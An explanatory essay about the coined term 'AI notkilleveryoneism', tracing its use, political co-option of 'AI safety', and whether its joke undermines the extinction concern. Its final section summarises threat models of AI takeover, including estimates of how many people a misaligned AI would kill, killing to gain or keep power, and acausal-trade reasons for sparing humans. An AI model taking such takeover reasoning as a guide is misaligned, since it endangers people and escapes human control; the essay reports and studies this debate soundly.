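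There was also a political problem. The person who had attended the White House committee's panel worried that "AI safety" would become another name for what conservatives call "woke AI". In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger writes that people have since conflated "AI safety" with wokeness, and that the Trump administration and technology interests have used this to dismiss worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction together. Some organisations have switched to "AI security", and the British institute changed its name accordingly. The commenter who praised the stability of "don't kill everyone" had similarly argued that voters who dislike being lectured by chatbots will assume a warning about extinction is the same programme in disguise, and that lobbyists can't explain the difference to each of them. Opponents could mock "notkilleveryoneism", but they would find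 it hard to present it as a diversity policy.

### Why not a more dignified word?

Listeners can soften a sober phrase, which is a reason to accept the embarrassment of a clumsy one. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 16 May 2023 (*Oversight of A.I*, 2023), turned Altman's remark about "the continued existence of humanity" into one about jobs. Altman agreed that there would be an effect on jobs and said he was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be" (CNN, 2023). In the reply that CNN quotes, he did not return to extinction.

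The blunter word was already in use by the time of the hearing, so the hearing can't have inspired it. Blumenthal may also have understood the remark and preferred to ask about something that worries voters. Either way, the wording let him take the remark less literally, because people use grand phrases like "the continued existence of humanity" for emphasis. If he had read out a remark that AI was the thing most likely to kill everyone, he could hardly have gone on to say that Altman may have had in mind the effect on jobs.

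Soon afterwards, a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly AI newsletter explained why the term "existential" is particularly easy to co-opt, or in the reader's words, "basically begging for it". An existential threat is a threat to the existence of something, not necessarily humanity, so a person can correctly speak of an existential threat to employment. After enough of these uses, "existential" just means "very serious".

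The reader preferred "omnicide risk", from the Latin for killing all, but admitted that it could be co-opted too. People could start saying "the omnicide of artists" to mean that every artist had lost their job. Once listeners were used to that, people could claim that a policy would "avert the omnicide risk" even if it had nothing to do with extinction.

"Existential threat" and "omnicide" are easier to co-opt because a writer can put any victim after "existential threat to" or "omnicide of". "Notkilleveryoneism" already includes its victim. To use it about artists, you would have to replace "everyone" with "artists", which would visibly make it a different word. Something similar happened in the argument over "alignment", when the commenter called people who mainly want chatbots to be polite "AI-don't-say-mean-things-ists". The new name didn't change the meaning of "AI-don't-kill-everyone-ists".

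"Omnicide" is also more dignified, and could appear in the title of a Senate hearing. That dignity is a second weakness by the reasoning behind "notkilleveryoneism", because it also makes the word suitable for a corporate report.

Comparing the name with "extinction risk" helps show how much the clumsiness adds, since that phrase is about as literal but respectable. The heads of the three leading AI companies signed a statement about extinction risk in 2023. So a company can admit that AI might kill everyone, at least when the statement is dignified, is about AI in general and has many other signatories. It is much harder to imagine the same executives signing a statement on notkilleveryoneism. But they didn't co-opt "extinction", because signing didn't change its meaning, so a literal phrase may be enough protection without being silly.

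### What bluntness can't prevent

Talk of danger can also be good advertising. Jackson expected people to claim that OpenAI had shelved its model to excite investors and the public, and agreed that alarming talk from AI executives has helped make their products seem powerful. But some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models, and investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk about model safety. If talk of danger does attract business, then part of what is supposed to deter a company from using the word would actually benefit it, and the company might use the word gladly.

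The joke makes the name even easier to adopt. An admission has consequences for the speaker only if the audience believes it is sincere, and a half-joking word lets the speaker mean it or not, as convenient. An engineer at an AI company could wear "notkilleveryoneist" on a T-shirt without admitting anything. Enough ironic use would make the word lose its force, even if nobody redefined it.

Loose talk could also stretch the name's meaning. "Bullying" was a fairly plain word, and its meaning still widened. People say that a job is killing them, and they say "everyone" when they mean many people. Mowshowitz's newsletter itself described the signatories of the 2023 statement as what one could reasonably call "everyone".

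Even if the word keeps its meaning, it names a goal without specifying what counts as working towards it. A company could say that it builds the most powerful models because a careful developer had better get there first, and call that notkilleveryoneism. Christiano had made the same objection to defining alignment by good outcomes. Work on chatbot manners could count too. Another participant in the forum argument held that engineers who can't stop their model from swearing when a user tries to make it swear probably can't stop it from blowing up the planet either. If that is right, work on swearing legitimately counts as notkilleveryoneism, and the name doesn't clearly separate preventing extinction from improving chatbot manners.

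The blunt name also doesn't stop researchers from assuming that "solving alignment" means making sure AI doesn't kill everyone. Krueger thinks this assumption ignores other routes to disaster, such as competition that leaves AI serving companies' profits at people's expense.

Nobody has tested "AI notkilleveryoneism" under the conditions in which other terms lost their meaning. On Albergotti's account, "AI safety" kept its narrow meaning while a small group used it among themselves, but took on other meanings after ChatGPT, when money and attention arrived. A term that has never had much of either would keep its meaning whether or not it was blunt. If its intended users avoid it too, because it makes them sound unserious or claims more than they believe, then it keeps its meaning only through disuse, which would protect any ugly word.

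## Who took the word up, and who did not?

By May 2023 a handful of writers had taken up the word. They already worried about extinction and wrote for readers who knew the arguments, so they rarely defined it. Some used it as technical shorthand, and others as a name for their own side or as part of a joke.

Soares used "notkilleveryoneism" as shorthand in an essay that MIRI published on 21 March 2023, with "(alignment)" straight after it. He had complained about the word "alignment" but still needed it to explain its replacement. He also complained that the kind of problem he was describing went largely unrecognised and that recent plans didn't discuss it. The new word was a little narrower than "alignment" because it referred to the part he thought was missing, which determines whether anybody survives.

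Mowshowitz used the word to label a debate. After *TIME* ran Yudkowsky's article at the end of March 2023, Mowshowitz complained in a long post about the reactions that many people had gone back to "all the standard Bad AI NotKillEveryoneism takes". His example was the argument that future AI systems won't be dangerous because the ones so far haven't been. He answered that nobody on Yudkowsky's side had predicted much danger from systems like the current ones. His newsletter had been quoting bad takes every week, but in April he said he was glad to have moved away from this. He still had to put together a card of answers, and in the meantime he offered readers a bingo card, presumably so that they could tick off the stock objections.

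The same issue had an item headed "People Are Worried AI Might Kill Everyone", about a front-page story in the *Financial Times* and other attempts to explain the danger. Mowshowitz used the plain phrase for the news and the coined word for arguments that his regular readers had heard many times. The "-ism" also made the phrase easier to put in front of another noun, where "kill everyone" is awkward. "Bad AI safety takes" would have been easy to say, but it would have covered a wider subject, including bad takes about self-driving cars.

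Soares had used the word for a kind of alignment problem, but the personal blog post *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, from 10 May, also used it to cover the politics of holding AI back. The blogger hoped that people could now admit how hard the problem is. They might then have to manage it by "social coordination" for quite a long time before anyone found a technical solution. Extending the word this way is sensible, because an agreement not to build a dangerous system could keep everyone alive without aligning anything, and so fits more easily under "notkilleveryoneism" than under "alignment".

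An account on X uses the word in its name, "AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes". *AI Safety Memes Wiki*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, announces a large collection of memes, mostly from that account, that Victor Li and other contributors compiled for AISafety.info. The post recommends memes as a way to make key points memorable and easy to share. The collection's title nevertheless uses "AI safety", which the compilers may have chosen so that newcomers could find it. People who follow the account may share the fear behind its name or may just like the jokes.

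There is less evidence of people using the word to describe themselves. In a forum exchange about whether to make AI development morally shameful, written after the 2023 statement on extinction risk, one participant argued that most people were already on "team 'AI Notkilleveryoneism'" rather than with the accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. The participant added that people on this team just didn't know how many others were on it. The other participant cited a survey in which 55% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed, and was confused that the movement seemed to be "both a tiny minority and a majority at the same time".

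The word names both an aim, preventing human extinction by AI, and a position, that extinction matters more than AI's other dangers. The survey covered only the aim, and there is some evidence that the public doesn't hold the position. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a marketing group, found that the public ranks existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. Many of the 55% probably don't think of themselves as part of a team.

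### Where the word is missing

A search for the word together with the names of major newspapers found no article that used it. A search of the archive where most AI researchers post their papers found none with the word in its title or in the excerpts displayed. Such searches can miss a single quotation deep in an article, and these did not cover AI companies' own documents or any laws. Better evidence comes from a few texts whose writers had good reason to use the word but didn't.

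The December 2023 paper *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* discusses the quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety, and criticizes nearly all the common names for the two camps. It argues that "long term" is probably inaccurate, because uncontrolled AI could cause serious harm within ten years, and that the term also lets people congratulate themselves on their farsightedness. "Safety" is misleading if it refers only to extinction, because that implies biased AI is not a safety issue for the people it affects. "Alignment" can be a euphemism for harms that people would otherwise discuss in "more confronting terms".

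The last objection is close to the reason for coining "notkilleveryoneism", which is a very confronting term. The paper doesn't list the term, even to reject it. It uses "Ethics" and "Alignment", capitalized, as admittedly imperfect names for the two stereotypes. "Notkilleveryoneism" would have been a strange choice for a paper meant to calm a quarrel, because one side had invented it partly to exclude the other side's problems.

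For the *New Yorker* article *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Marantz (2024) went to dinner parties in the San Francisco Bay Area with people who think about AI and extinction for a living. He didn't mention notkilleveryoneism, although Soares and Mowshowitz had used it a year earlier. He did explain other slang, including "timelines", which are predictions of when AI will reach certain abilities, and "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will annihilate everyone. He also gave three names for the pessimists: "A.I. safetyists", "decelerationists" and, when they feel especially panicky, "A.I. doomers". Someone at the dinners may have said notkilleveryoneism, but a reporter collecting odd words would probably have wanted to include it.

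Marantz did report a coinage from the other side that had caught on. A group of programmers and artists who met in live audio chats on Twitter initially had no name for themselves, but eventually chose "effective accelerationism", a parody of "effective altruism", and shortened it to "e/acc". The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen added "E/acc" to his profile on X. So an online in-joke can become a name that people use publicly and magazines print. "E/acc" had the advantage of being five characters long, and its supporters could add a fast-forward symbol to their display names. Marantz writes that their opponents used a stop or pause button, which conveyed what they wanted done about AI without words.

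Some accelerationists also seemed not to mind if humanity as we know it came to an end, which made the joke in "-ism" a little less absurd. One of the movement's leaders wrote that intelligence would have to move to "non-biological substrates" to spread to the stars. Katja Grace, a researcher who hosted some of the dinners, told Marantz that her circle had long warned that AI might kill all humans, and had never expected to have to add that this would be bad.

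People who campaign about extinction have become blunter since then without needing the word. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a 2026 event in Berkeley where online video makers learned how to talk to the public about AI catastrophe. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research nonprofit, told them that technical terms like "mesa-optimizers" mean nothing to ordinary people. He has had more success in bars and airports with "I think we might all die". The British campaign group ControlAI has worked with creators on videos with titles like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, said that one of his flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", and then it got 10 million views.

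All of these speakers agree with the people who coined "notkilleveryoneism" that soft words make the danger too easy to ignore. But they chose ordinary verbs, which are just as blunt and need no explanation. Someone who hears "we might all die" can ask what the speaker means without first having to take apart a word like "notkilleveryoneism".

A new word from X can still reach the general public if people need it. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) gives the example of "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined there in 2025 and which helped name a major trend in how businesses use AI. It means getting an AI to write software from casual instructions, which many people had just started doing and had no short name for. "Notkilleveryoneism" was a new name for an old worry, and it competed with several established terms and a plain English sentence.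 In September 2026, posts on X by two Anthropic employees set off a wave of news coverage about AI's dangers, and Axios reported the warning of extinction in plain words, which made the coined word unnecessary.

### "Doomer" and the missing name

Reporters and critics also need a name for the people, and one critic blamed Yudkowsky for leaving them without one. This commenter, in the forum argument about "doomer", recalled that Yudkowsky had campaigned against both "AI safety" and "AI alignment". The commenter thought the replacement was unsuitable and pointed out that it hadn't caught on, since even the post that started the argument didn't mention it. Because critics would be told that "AI safety" now referred to other people and that "doomer" was rude, the commenter chose to be rude rather than inaccurate.

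The commenter added that a movement that spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme can't expect people to have no name for it. The commenter said its members were responsible for finding a good name, and promised to use one as soon as they agreed on it. Someone in the same discussion restated this as a mock commandment against removing words from other people's vocabulary without a suitable replacement.

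Commenters objected to different parts of this. One proposed that somebody should start using a catchy name and see if it spread, without waiting for everyone to agree. "Notkilleveryoneism" began that way, so the method had already failed once, though possibly because the name wasn't catchy. Another commenter suggested "AI pessimist", which they thought wasn't terrible, but they expected newcomers to take it over if it caught on, as had happened with "AI safety". Companies would have little reason to do that, since a reputation for pessimism doesn't help them sell anything, but people who are pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs or art could reasonably claim the name.

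The most damaging reply was that the people said to have taken over the term "AI safety" usually call their work "AI ethics". If so, a critic can say "AI safety" and be both polite and accurate.

Later usage mostly supports that reply. In June 2024 Häggström wrote that the main characteristic of work on AI safety is its focus on existential risk, and called the people who do it "AI safetyists". He supports them, but their critics use the term too. In *AI Safety, Explained*, a hostile account, Torres (2026) wrote in September that "AI safety" and "ASI [artificial superintelligence] existential risk" had gone mainstream, thanks to what looked like a coordinated effort to publicise a resignation from Anthropic. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the cause of preventing extinction by superintelligence "sometimes dubbed AI safety". Yudkowsky could not make people give up the old name, and they seem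 to have kept using it.

Many people still use "AI safety" for harms much smaller than extinction, but readers can usually tell from the rest of an article which kind of safety the writer means. Critics who want to name the movement also rarely have to use "doomer" for lack of another word.

The commenter may have been sincere in offering to switch, but most political use of "doomer" doesn't come from people who lack another name. Political groups with backing from Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with Donald Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress. David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' bad feelings about AI. Neither seems likely to have switched to a politer word if the movement had agreed on one in 2023.

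Other critics have coined their own name. Torres writes about "TESCREAL folks", using an acronym for transhumanism, longtermism and five other movements that needs more explaining than "notkilleveryoneism". *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* reports that people who worry about extinction consider the label unfair because it lumps together overlapping but distinct communities.

"Doomer" is also a poor substitute for "notkilleveryoneist", because a doomer expects disaster, while a notkilleveryoneist wants to prevent one. At one of the dinners that Marantz attended, the programmer Paul Crowley put his p(doom) well above 80%. Grace would say only that hers was between 10% and 90%, and added that even 10% would be unacceptably high. "Doomer" suits Crowley better than Grace, but both could call themselves notkilleveryoneists without saying anything about the odds. The old names share this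 advantage, since people can work on AI safety whether they think disaster is likely or only possible.

### The word in 2025 and 2026

People have used the word mostly on X, so checking whether Yudkowsky and the meme account still use it would mean going through their posts there. Longer writing from 2025 and 2026 gives only hints. Yudkowsky and Soares were still blunt in their 2025 book, but its title is a plain sentence that a bookshop customer could understand.

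Mowshowitz still writes about the subject every week. His *AI #193* (2026), from 5 November, opens with Anthropic's warning, in the papers it filed to sell shares to the public, that it might soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which he called "highly scary". *AI #197* (2026), four weeks later, opens mostly with AI and code-breaking. Neither opening uses "notkilleveryoneism". This is only weak evidence that he has given the word up, because in April 2023 it came near the end of a long table of contents, after the week's news about jobs and products.

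MIRI chose the word "superintelligence" for the public rather than "notkilleveryoneism". In November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign about extinction risk, with a video for cinemas and outdoor advertising planned for New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, objected that the campaign relies on the word without defining it, even on its website. A viewer who doesn't know the term might confuse it with the Trump administration's use of "Super Intelligence". The video gives no argument for its claim that superintelligence threatens everything we love, so rcc thought it would only convince people that human extinction is bad, which they already believed. Another user replied that the advertisement seemed fine, because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea behind it.

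The video failed, in rcc's view, to connect AI with extinction. "Notkilleveryoneism" would have made that connection, but it wouldn't have explained why a superintelligence would kill anyone, and a cinema audience would have had to work out how to read it. "AI could kill everyone" makes the same connection in ordinary words.

The meaning of "notkilleveryoneism" seems to have stayed the same among people who use it. Soares applied it to technical problems, Mowshowitz to a debate and the forum participants to a team, but in each case the danger was human extinction. None of them used it for biased algorithms, lost jobs or rude chatbots. The blogger extended it furthest, from research to politics, by including attempts to hold AI back, but the goal stayed the same. So far, though, nearly everyone who has used the word in writing has wanted it to mean exactly that.

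## Did the joke make the concern seem unserious?

Within six weeks of Soares's essay, LessWrong users were arguing about whether the word sounded silly. On 28 April 2023, a user called bhauth published a one-minute post titled "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, an index of the forum's posts about its own vocabulary, lists it with 13 points from readers' votes and 27 comments. That score is low for this kind of complaint, compared with 217 points for a 2024 post that called "slow takeoff" a terrible term. The low score doesn't mean readers liked the word, since they may have thought the complaint too obvious to upvote.

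"Sounds dumb" could refer to any of three independent faults: the word is awkward to say, it sounds like a private joke, or the "-ism" makes a danger sound like a creed.

"AI notkilleveryoneism" is an awkward name, but awkwardness alone doesn't make a subject seem frivolous. "Electroencephalography" also has nine syllables, and people take neurologists seriously. The last seven syllables of "AI notkilleveryoneism" run together without a space, and the hyphenation software behind the LessWrong index splits them as "notkil-lev-ery-oneism". Length can't be the only problem, because *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has ten syllables and is easy to say. That title is a sentence made of ordinary words, and a speaker needs to say it only once or twice, while the name of a field comes up often and has to fit into sentences like "I work on AI safety".

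### Whether to sound embarrassed

The complaint about joking is harder to answer. TristanTrim made it about another of the community's words, "FOOM", in *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI* (2025). FOOM means a sudden, enormous jump in an AI's abilities, and the post expands it as "Fast Onset of Overwhelming Mastery". TristanTrim enjoys Yudkowsky's "goofy literary flair", but doubts that many people like "silly terms in their serious topics", and suggests the duller "sudden capabilities increase". The objection rests on the idea that each speaker has a limited number of "weirdness points" before listeners lose patience. Telling the world to stop building AGI because it will kill everyone already uses up many of them. So a joke can use up patience that the argument needs, even if nobody laughs at the idea of extinction.

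There is also a case for joking. One participant in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion wrote that people with a far-out claim can either engineer their language until the claim sounds normal, or accept that it sounds crazy and use words that show they know it. The participant mostly preferred the second tactic, and thought people should stop resisting comparisons with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. "Notkilleveryoneism" fits this advice well, because someone who uses it has plainly noticed how the worry sounds, and a crank might not have.

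*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* gives nearly the opposite advice. It argues that people will tend to treat the belief that AI will kill us all as shameful if you act ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously if you act as if it's obvious and serious. It recommends reminding dismissive listeners that Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers say the problem is real, then asking what the listener knows that those people don't. It would be hard to say this seriously just after saying "notkilleveryoneism". The essay's support includes anecdotes, such as one about a dinner with an elected official, so it doesn't show how often the approach works.

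Which advice is better probably depends on the listener. Someone who has already decided that the idea comes from films may warm to a speaker who jokes about it. But someone with no opinion will take cues from the speaker about how worried to be, and a joke suggests that the speaker isn't very worried. The first kind of listener was probably more common in early 2023 than in late 2026, when newspapers were reporting an Anthropic researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction as ordinary news, so there is less need for the joke now.

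An odd term can also shift the conversation from AI to the term itself. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, calls "p(doom)" an "extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic". Accelerationists commonly reply that the number is made up, and when someone tries to explain probability theory to them, the accelerationists often end up denying that probabilities are valid at all. "Notkilleveryoneism" invites a shorter digression about whether it is a real word. "P(doom)" also suggests that a term can spread without persuading anyone, because it was familiar enough by 2024 for the *New Yorker* to explain it.

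### Whether "-ism" makes it an ideology

The forum post that began the argument about "doomer" explains why a label for believers can be harmful. People who hold a belief because of the evidence can drop it when the evidence changes. Once the belief is part of their identity and their friendships, changing their minds becomes socially harder. The label also helps their opponents, who can dismiss them as people more easily than they can dismiss their arguments.

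The suffix "-ism" encourages this way of talking. In the exchange about making AI development shameful, one participant discussed whether "AI Notkilleveryoneism" was a real minority or only an imagined one. The participant warned that it would lose status if it entered a moral duel with AI developers, and would then find it harder to win over people who privately agreed. This is sensible advice for a movement, but the risk of extinction is the same whatever the movement's status and whether or not people admit to believing in it.

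However, *Response to nostalgebraist*, a forum essay that answers another blogger's criticism of "doomers", uses the word to keep the ideology of longtermism out of the discussion. One of its headings states that the "notkilleveryoneism" pitch "is not about longtermism, and that's fine". Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a leading moral priority, and some arguments for preventing extinction depend on it because they count the enormous number of people who could live in the future. The blunt pitch doesn't depend on those people, since someone who gives no thought to the far future can still object to dying in the next decade along with their children.

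The "-ism" suffix needn't do much harm among people who know what the word refers to. Many serious causes have names ending in "-ism". Environmentalism is one, and the problems it addresses have their own names, such as "pollution" and "climate change". Similarly, people can use "extinction risk" to discuss the danger from AI without referring to the movement.

The same essay says that its writer sometimes identifies as a "doomer", which may be bad for public relations but "sounds cool". Some of the appeal of "notkilleveryoneism" is probably similar. People on a forum choose words partly to amuse one another, which is harmless until they use the same words with strangers.

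### Brexit, YIMBY and other silly names

Causes with silly names have often done well. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing*, a complaint about "FOOM", one commenter listed counterexamples. As the commenter recalled, "Brexit" began as a joking play on "Grexit", the word for a Greek exit from the euro, when the Liberal Democrats were the only major British party in favour of a referendum. The movement for building more housing is called "YIMBY" ("yes in my back yard"), a silly name based on another silly name, "NIMBY", but it has built a coalition and changed policy. Opponents of HB 1557, a Florida law that restricts teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity, called it the "Don't Say Gay" bill, and the commenter thought the name had effectively turned respectable people against it. The list also included #MeToo, "junk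 bonds", and "unicorn", the name for a start-up worth more than a billion dollars.

These examples show that people can stop hearing a joke. By the time the British government had a minister for leaving the European Union, nobody was using "Brexit" as a joke about Greece. "FOOM" had a similar history on a much smaller scale. Another commenter in the thread traced it to a post by the economist Robin Hanson on 19 November 2008, when Hanson was arguing with Yudkowsky and doubted that any such jump would happen. The word sounds like a comic-book explosion, but it was good enough for a serious argument. "Notkilleveryoneism" might have lost its joke in the same way if enough people had used it.

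But the comparison is weaker than it looks. None of the successful names is longer than #BelieveWomen, which has four syllables. Some are also names for an opponent. "Don't Say Gay" was supposed to make the law look ridiculous, and "RINO", for "Republican in name only", is an insult. The commenter's last example was "woke", which activists had used to gather an international coalition of politicians, academics and voters against the thing it named. The silly word succeeded, but the way it was used should worry people who are considering a silly name for themselves.

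The list also leaves out the failures. People remember "Brexit" because Britain left, and they have forgotten the movements whose names helped to defeat them. So the examples show that a silly name doesn't always ruin a serious cause, but we can't use them to estimate how much a silly name hurts a cause on average.

The most important difference is in what people were arguing about. Everyone knew that Britain could leave the European Union and that a developer could put up a block of flats next door. They disagreed about whether these things would be good. With human extinction it is the other way round, since almost everyone agrees that it would be bad, and the dispute is about whether AI could cause it. Most listeners can't check that for themselves, so they have to decide whether the speaker is somebody to believe. A joke matters more there than it does in an argument about housing. (#MeToo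 was also about whom to believe, but there is nothing jokey about the words "me too".)

### Blunt names without the joke

People who disliked the joke had other names to choose from. Eighteen days after bhauth's post, another LessWrong user proposed calling the risk from unaligned AI a type of "accident risk". That term is sober, but it also covers minor accidents. Bensinger, quoted in *Don't call it AI alignment*, thought "AGI existential safety" seemed to be the most popular fairly unambiguous term, and was happy to use it until somebody found a better one. It isn't a joke, but it has nine syllables, like the word it would replace, and newcomers have to learn what "AGI" and "existential" mean.

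*Populectomy.ai* argues that AI will lead to a massive, violent reduction in the human population, and proposes "populectomy" as a name for this that is "sufficiently evocative and pithy, without being glib". The word avoids the joke, but it is still a coinage. It sounds like a surgical procedure, and readers have to work out its meaning from the ending of "appendectomy".

One well-known text avoided the problem by stating the concern in a full sentence. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. *Stop Me Before I Kill Again* (2023), a hostile blog post on Lawyers, Guns and Money, reproduces the statement.

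"Extinction" is as blunt as "kill everyone", but the rest of the sentence is cautious. It includes no probability and no demand that anyone stop doing anything, so people with very different expectations could sign it. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Their names probably did more for its credibility than its tone did. The participant who warned against a moral duel pointed out that most people follow experts when they can't judge a danger themselves, as they did with doctors on cigarettes and climatologists on global warming. Unlike a nickname, a signed statement gives people experts to follow.

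The statement was solemn, but it still drew scorn. A post on Lawyers, Guns and Money introduced it with "This is bullshit." The post contrasted the signatories with the biologists who met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, when people feared that recombinant DNA could produce monsters or new diseases. Those biologists assessed the dangers, recommended precautions and later developed guidelines as new areas of research opened up. The post's title compared the AI executives to a murderer who begs the police to catch him. The post objected to people warning of a danger while they continue to create it, and that objection would have applied equally to a funny statement. When someone sneers at "notkilleveryoneism", the joke may likewise be only a small part of the reason.

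The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is blunter than either the statement or the coinage. "Notkilleveryoneism" names an outcome to avoid, and the statement calls that outcome a risk, but the title predicts it, with a single condition. A title that makes a claim naturally raises the question of whether the claim is true. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares gave the title and went straight on to a reason for believing it, using an analogy with human evolution. He argued that an AI that mostly does what you want during training, while it is still "small and dumb", may be doing something slightly different, and that the difference can become very large once the AI is more capable.

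One sceptical reader, commenting at the online magazine The Argument, objected that intelligence doesn't "magically" let anyone accomplish whatever they want, and suggested considering how Albert Einstein fared in politics. The reader compared faith in intelligence to the US Air Force's faith in winning wars by bombing, and doubted that a million Einsteins in a data centre could control the world better than the Trump administration. Another critic of Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, far below their near-certainty, but agreed that the situation was dire. The critic thought a person was much more likely to die because of a misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident.

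Both objected to the claim and neither treated it as a joke. However, they are not typical listeners, because people who write long replies to an argument about AI already think it is worth answering.

MIRI had defended this style before the book came out. In its 2024 communications strategy, it described itself as "direct and blunt and honest" and wrote that its political demands were so large that only "the full unvarnished message" would get people to act on them. It expected some people to discount it or stop inviting it in the short term, but thought a reputation for straight talking was worth that. MIRI presented this as its considered judgement and cited no test of it.

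If MIRI is right, its argument supports the book's title much better than it supports "notkilleveryoneism". A reputation for straight talking depends on listeners being sure you mean what you say, and a half-joking name makes them less sure.

### How to measure the cost of the joke

An experiment could separate the effect of the joke from the effect of the bluntness. Researchers would randomly assign people to read one of three versions of a short argument, identical except for calling the subject "AI safety", "AI extinction risk" or "AI notkilleveryoneism". They would then ask how likely the danger was and whether people would support a law against it. Any difference in answers between the "safety" and "extinction risk" groups would mostly come from bluntness. Since "extinction risk" and "notkilleveryoneism" are about equally literal, any difference between those groups would mostly come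 from the joke and the clumsiness of the name.

We can't draw that distinction from simpler kinds of evidence. The survey about making extinction risk a global priority measured support for a sober sentence, so it isn't evidence of how people would have reacted to a silly one. The success of Spartz's retitled video is evidence about attention, and people often click on things they don't believe. Even a careful experiment on the phrase "AI could kill everyone" would test bluntness, and its result wouldn't apply to a word that is both blunt and facetious.

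The joke has probably done little harm overall, because few people outside the community ever came across the word. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay, remarks that the name "unsurprisingly" failed to catch on, without explaining why. It still credits the people the name was meant for with more intellectual authority and more sophisticated arguments than any of AI's other opponents. Its main complaint is that they have been too convincing. It argues that by spreading the belief that superintelligence is possible and immensely powerful, they inspired the founding of OpenAI and other labs. It predicts that if they also convince the US government, the government will build the technology for its military.

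## Does "everyone" say what the word's users believe?

Many people who fear an AI takeover don't expect it to kill everyone. Steven Byrnes, who studies the risks from brain-like AI, defended the "notkilleveryoneism" pitch in his essay *Response to nostalgebraist*, and one of these people objected to the word in a comment there. The commenter thought it less than 50% likely that literally all humans would die if misaligned AIs took over, and called the arguments for that outcome quite weak. The commenter also saw a substantial chance that at least a billion people would die.

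The commenter was almost certainly Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from autumn 2025, Greenblatt gives the same two reasons for expecting survivors. Bensinger of MIRI also mentions a participant called Ryan in comments on the same dispute.

### Why an AI might spare people

Like Soares in *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt expects that AIs with effectively all power and no reason to keep humans alive would kill everybody, probably as a by-product of their industry, for example by boiling the oceans. The two sides disagree about whether an AI would have some small reason to spare people, and whether a small reason would be enough.

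It might be enough because sparing people would take so little of an AI's time and resources. Greenblatt estimates that keeping humans physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. An AI that plans to spread across many galaxies would lose well under a billionth of its eventual resources. The survivors might live poorly, since the AI could put them in a shelter and wreck the biosphere outside.

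The small reason could be kindness, meaning only that the AI gives some weight to what weaker beings want. Greenblatt's comment compares this to how humans probably wouldn't kill all the aliens they came across. Christiano has similarly argued that an AI may well be somewhat nice to people, as people are to animals, according to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly* nice, a forum post that tried to get the two sides to debate this properly.

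An AI without any kindness might still keep people alive if somebody else offered something in return. The simplest such trade would be with an alien civilisation that the AI meets later and that wants humans to have survived. A stranger possibility is acausal trade, a deal between parties who never communicate but can each work out what the other would do. Suppose that history has many branches, as one reading of quantum mechanics holds, and that in some of them humans build an AI that does what they want. Those humans could decide to give a small part of their universe to whatever the hostile AI in our branch values, on condition that it spares the humans here. If the hostile AI can predict this decision, it has a reason to spare them. Decision theories differ on whether a rational agent would honour such a deal.

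Greenblatt thinks an AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small motive of one kind or the other. He gives a 20% chance that the motive wouldn't be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that an AI has such a motive and that it is enough. The motive could fail if several AIs were racing and couldn't coordinate, if an AI was so impatient that a month mattered to it, or if it never got round to such a trivial priority.

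He then estimates the chance of extinction, given a takeover, from three causes. Industrial expansion contributes about 15%, and the takeover itself adds 5%, because killing people might help an AI to win or to keep power. Another 4% comes from AIs that actively want people dead, or want to alter them so drastically that it amounts to killing them, for a total of roughly 25%. In the remaining 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die, so a takeover would kill around half of all people on average. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he finds it implausible that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone.

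### Objections to the survivors

A reader commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that caring slightly about something doesn't mean devoting a small share of your resources to it. If you value peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with humans, other things being equal, and still prefer whatever it could build in the galaxy it would lose by waiting for them. That galaxy would be only one in a billion, but it would contain a hundred billion stars.

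Greenblatt answered that he meant a different kind of caring, where you give up a small share of what you have even after you learn how rich you are. He said even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. The reader thought this described humans well but not AIs trained by reinforcement learning. So the very small sacrifice needed to spare humans makes survival likely only if the AI judges that sacrifice as a share of its wealth, and nobody knows whether it would.

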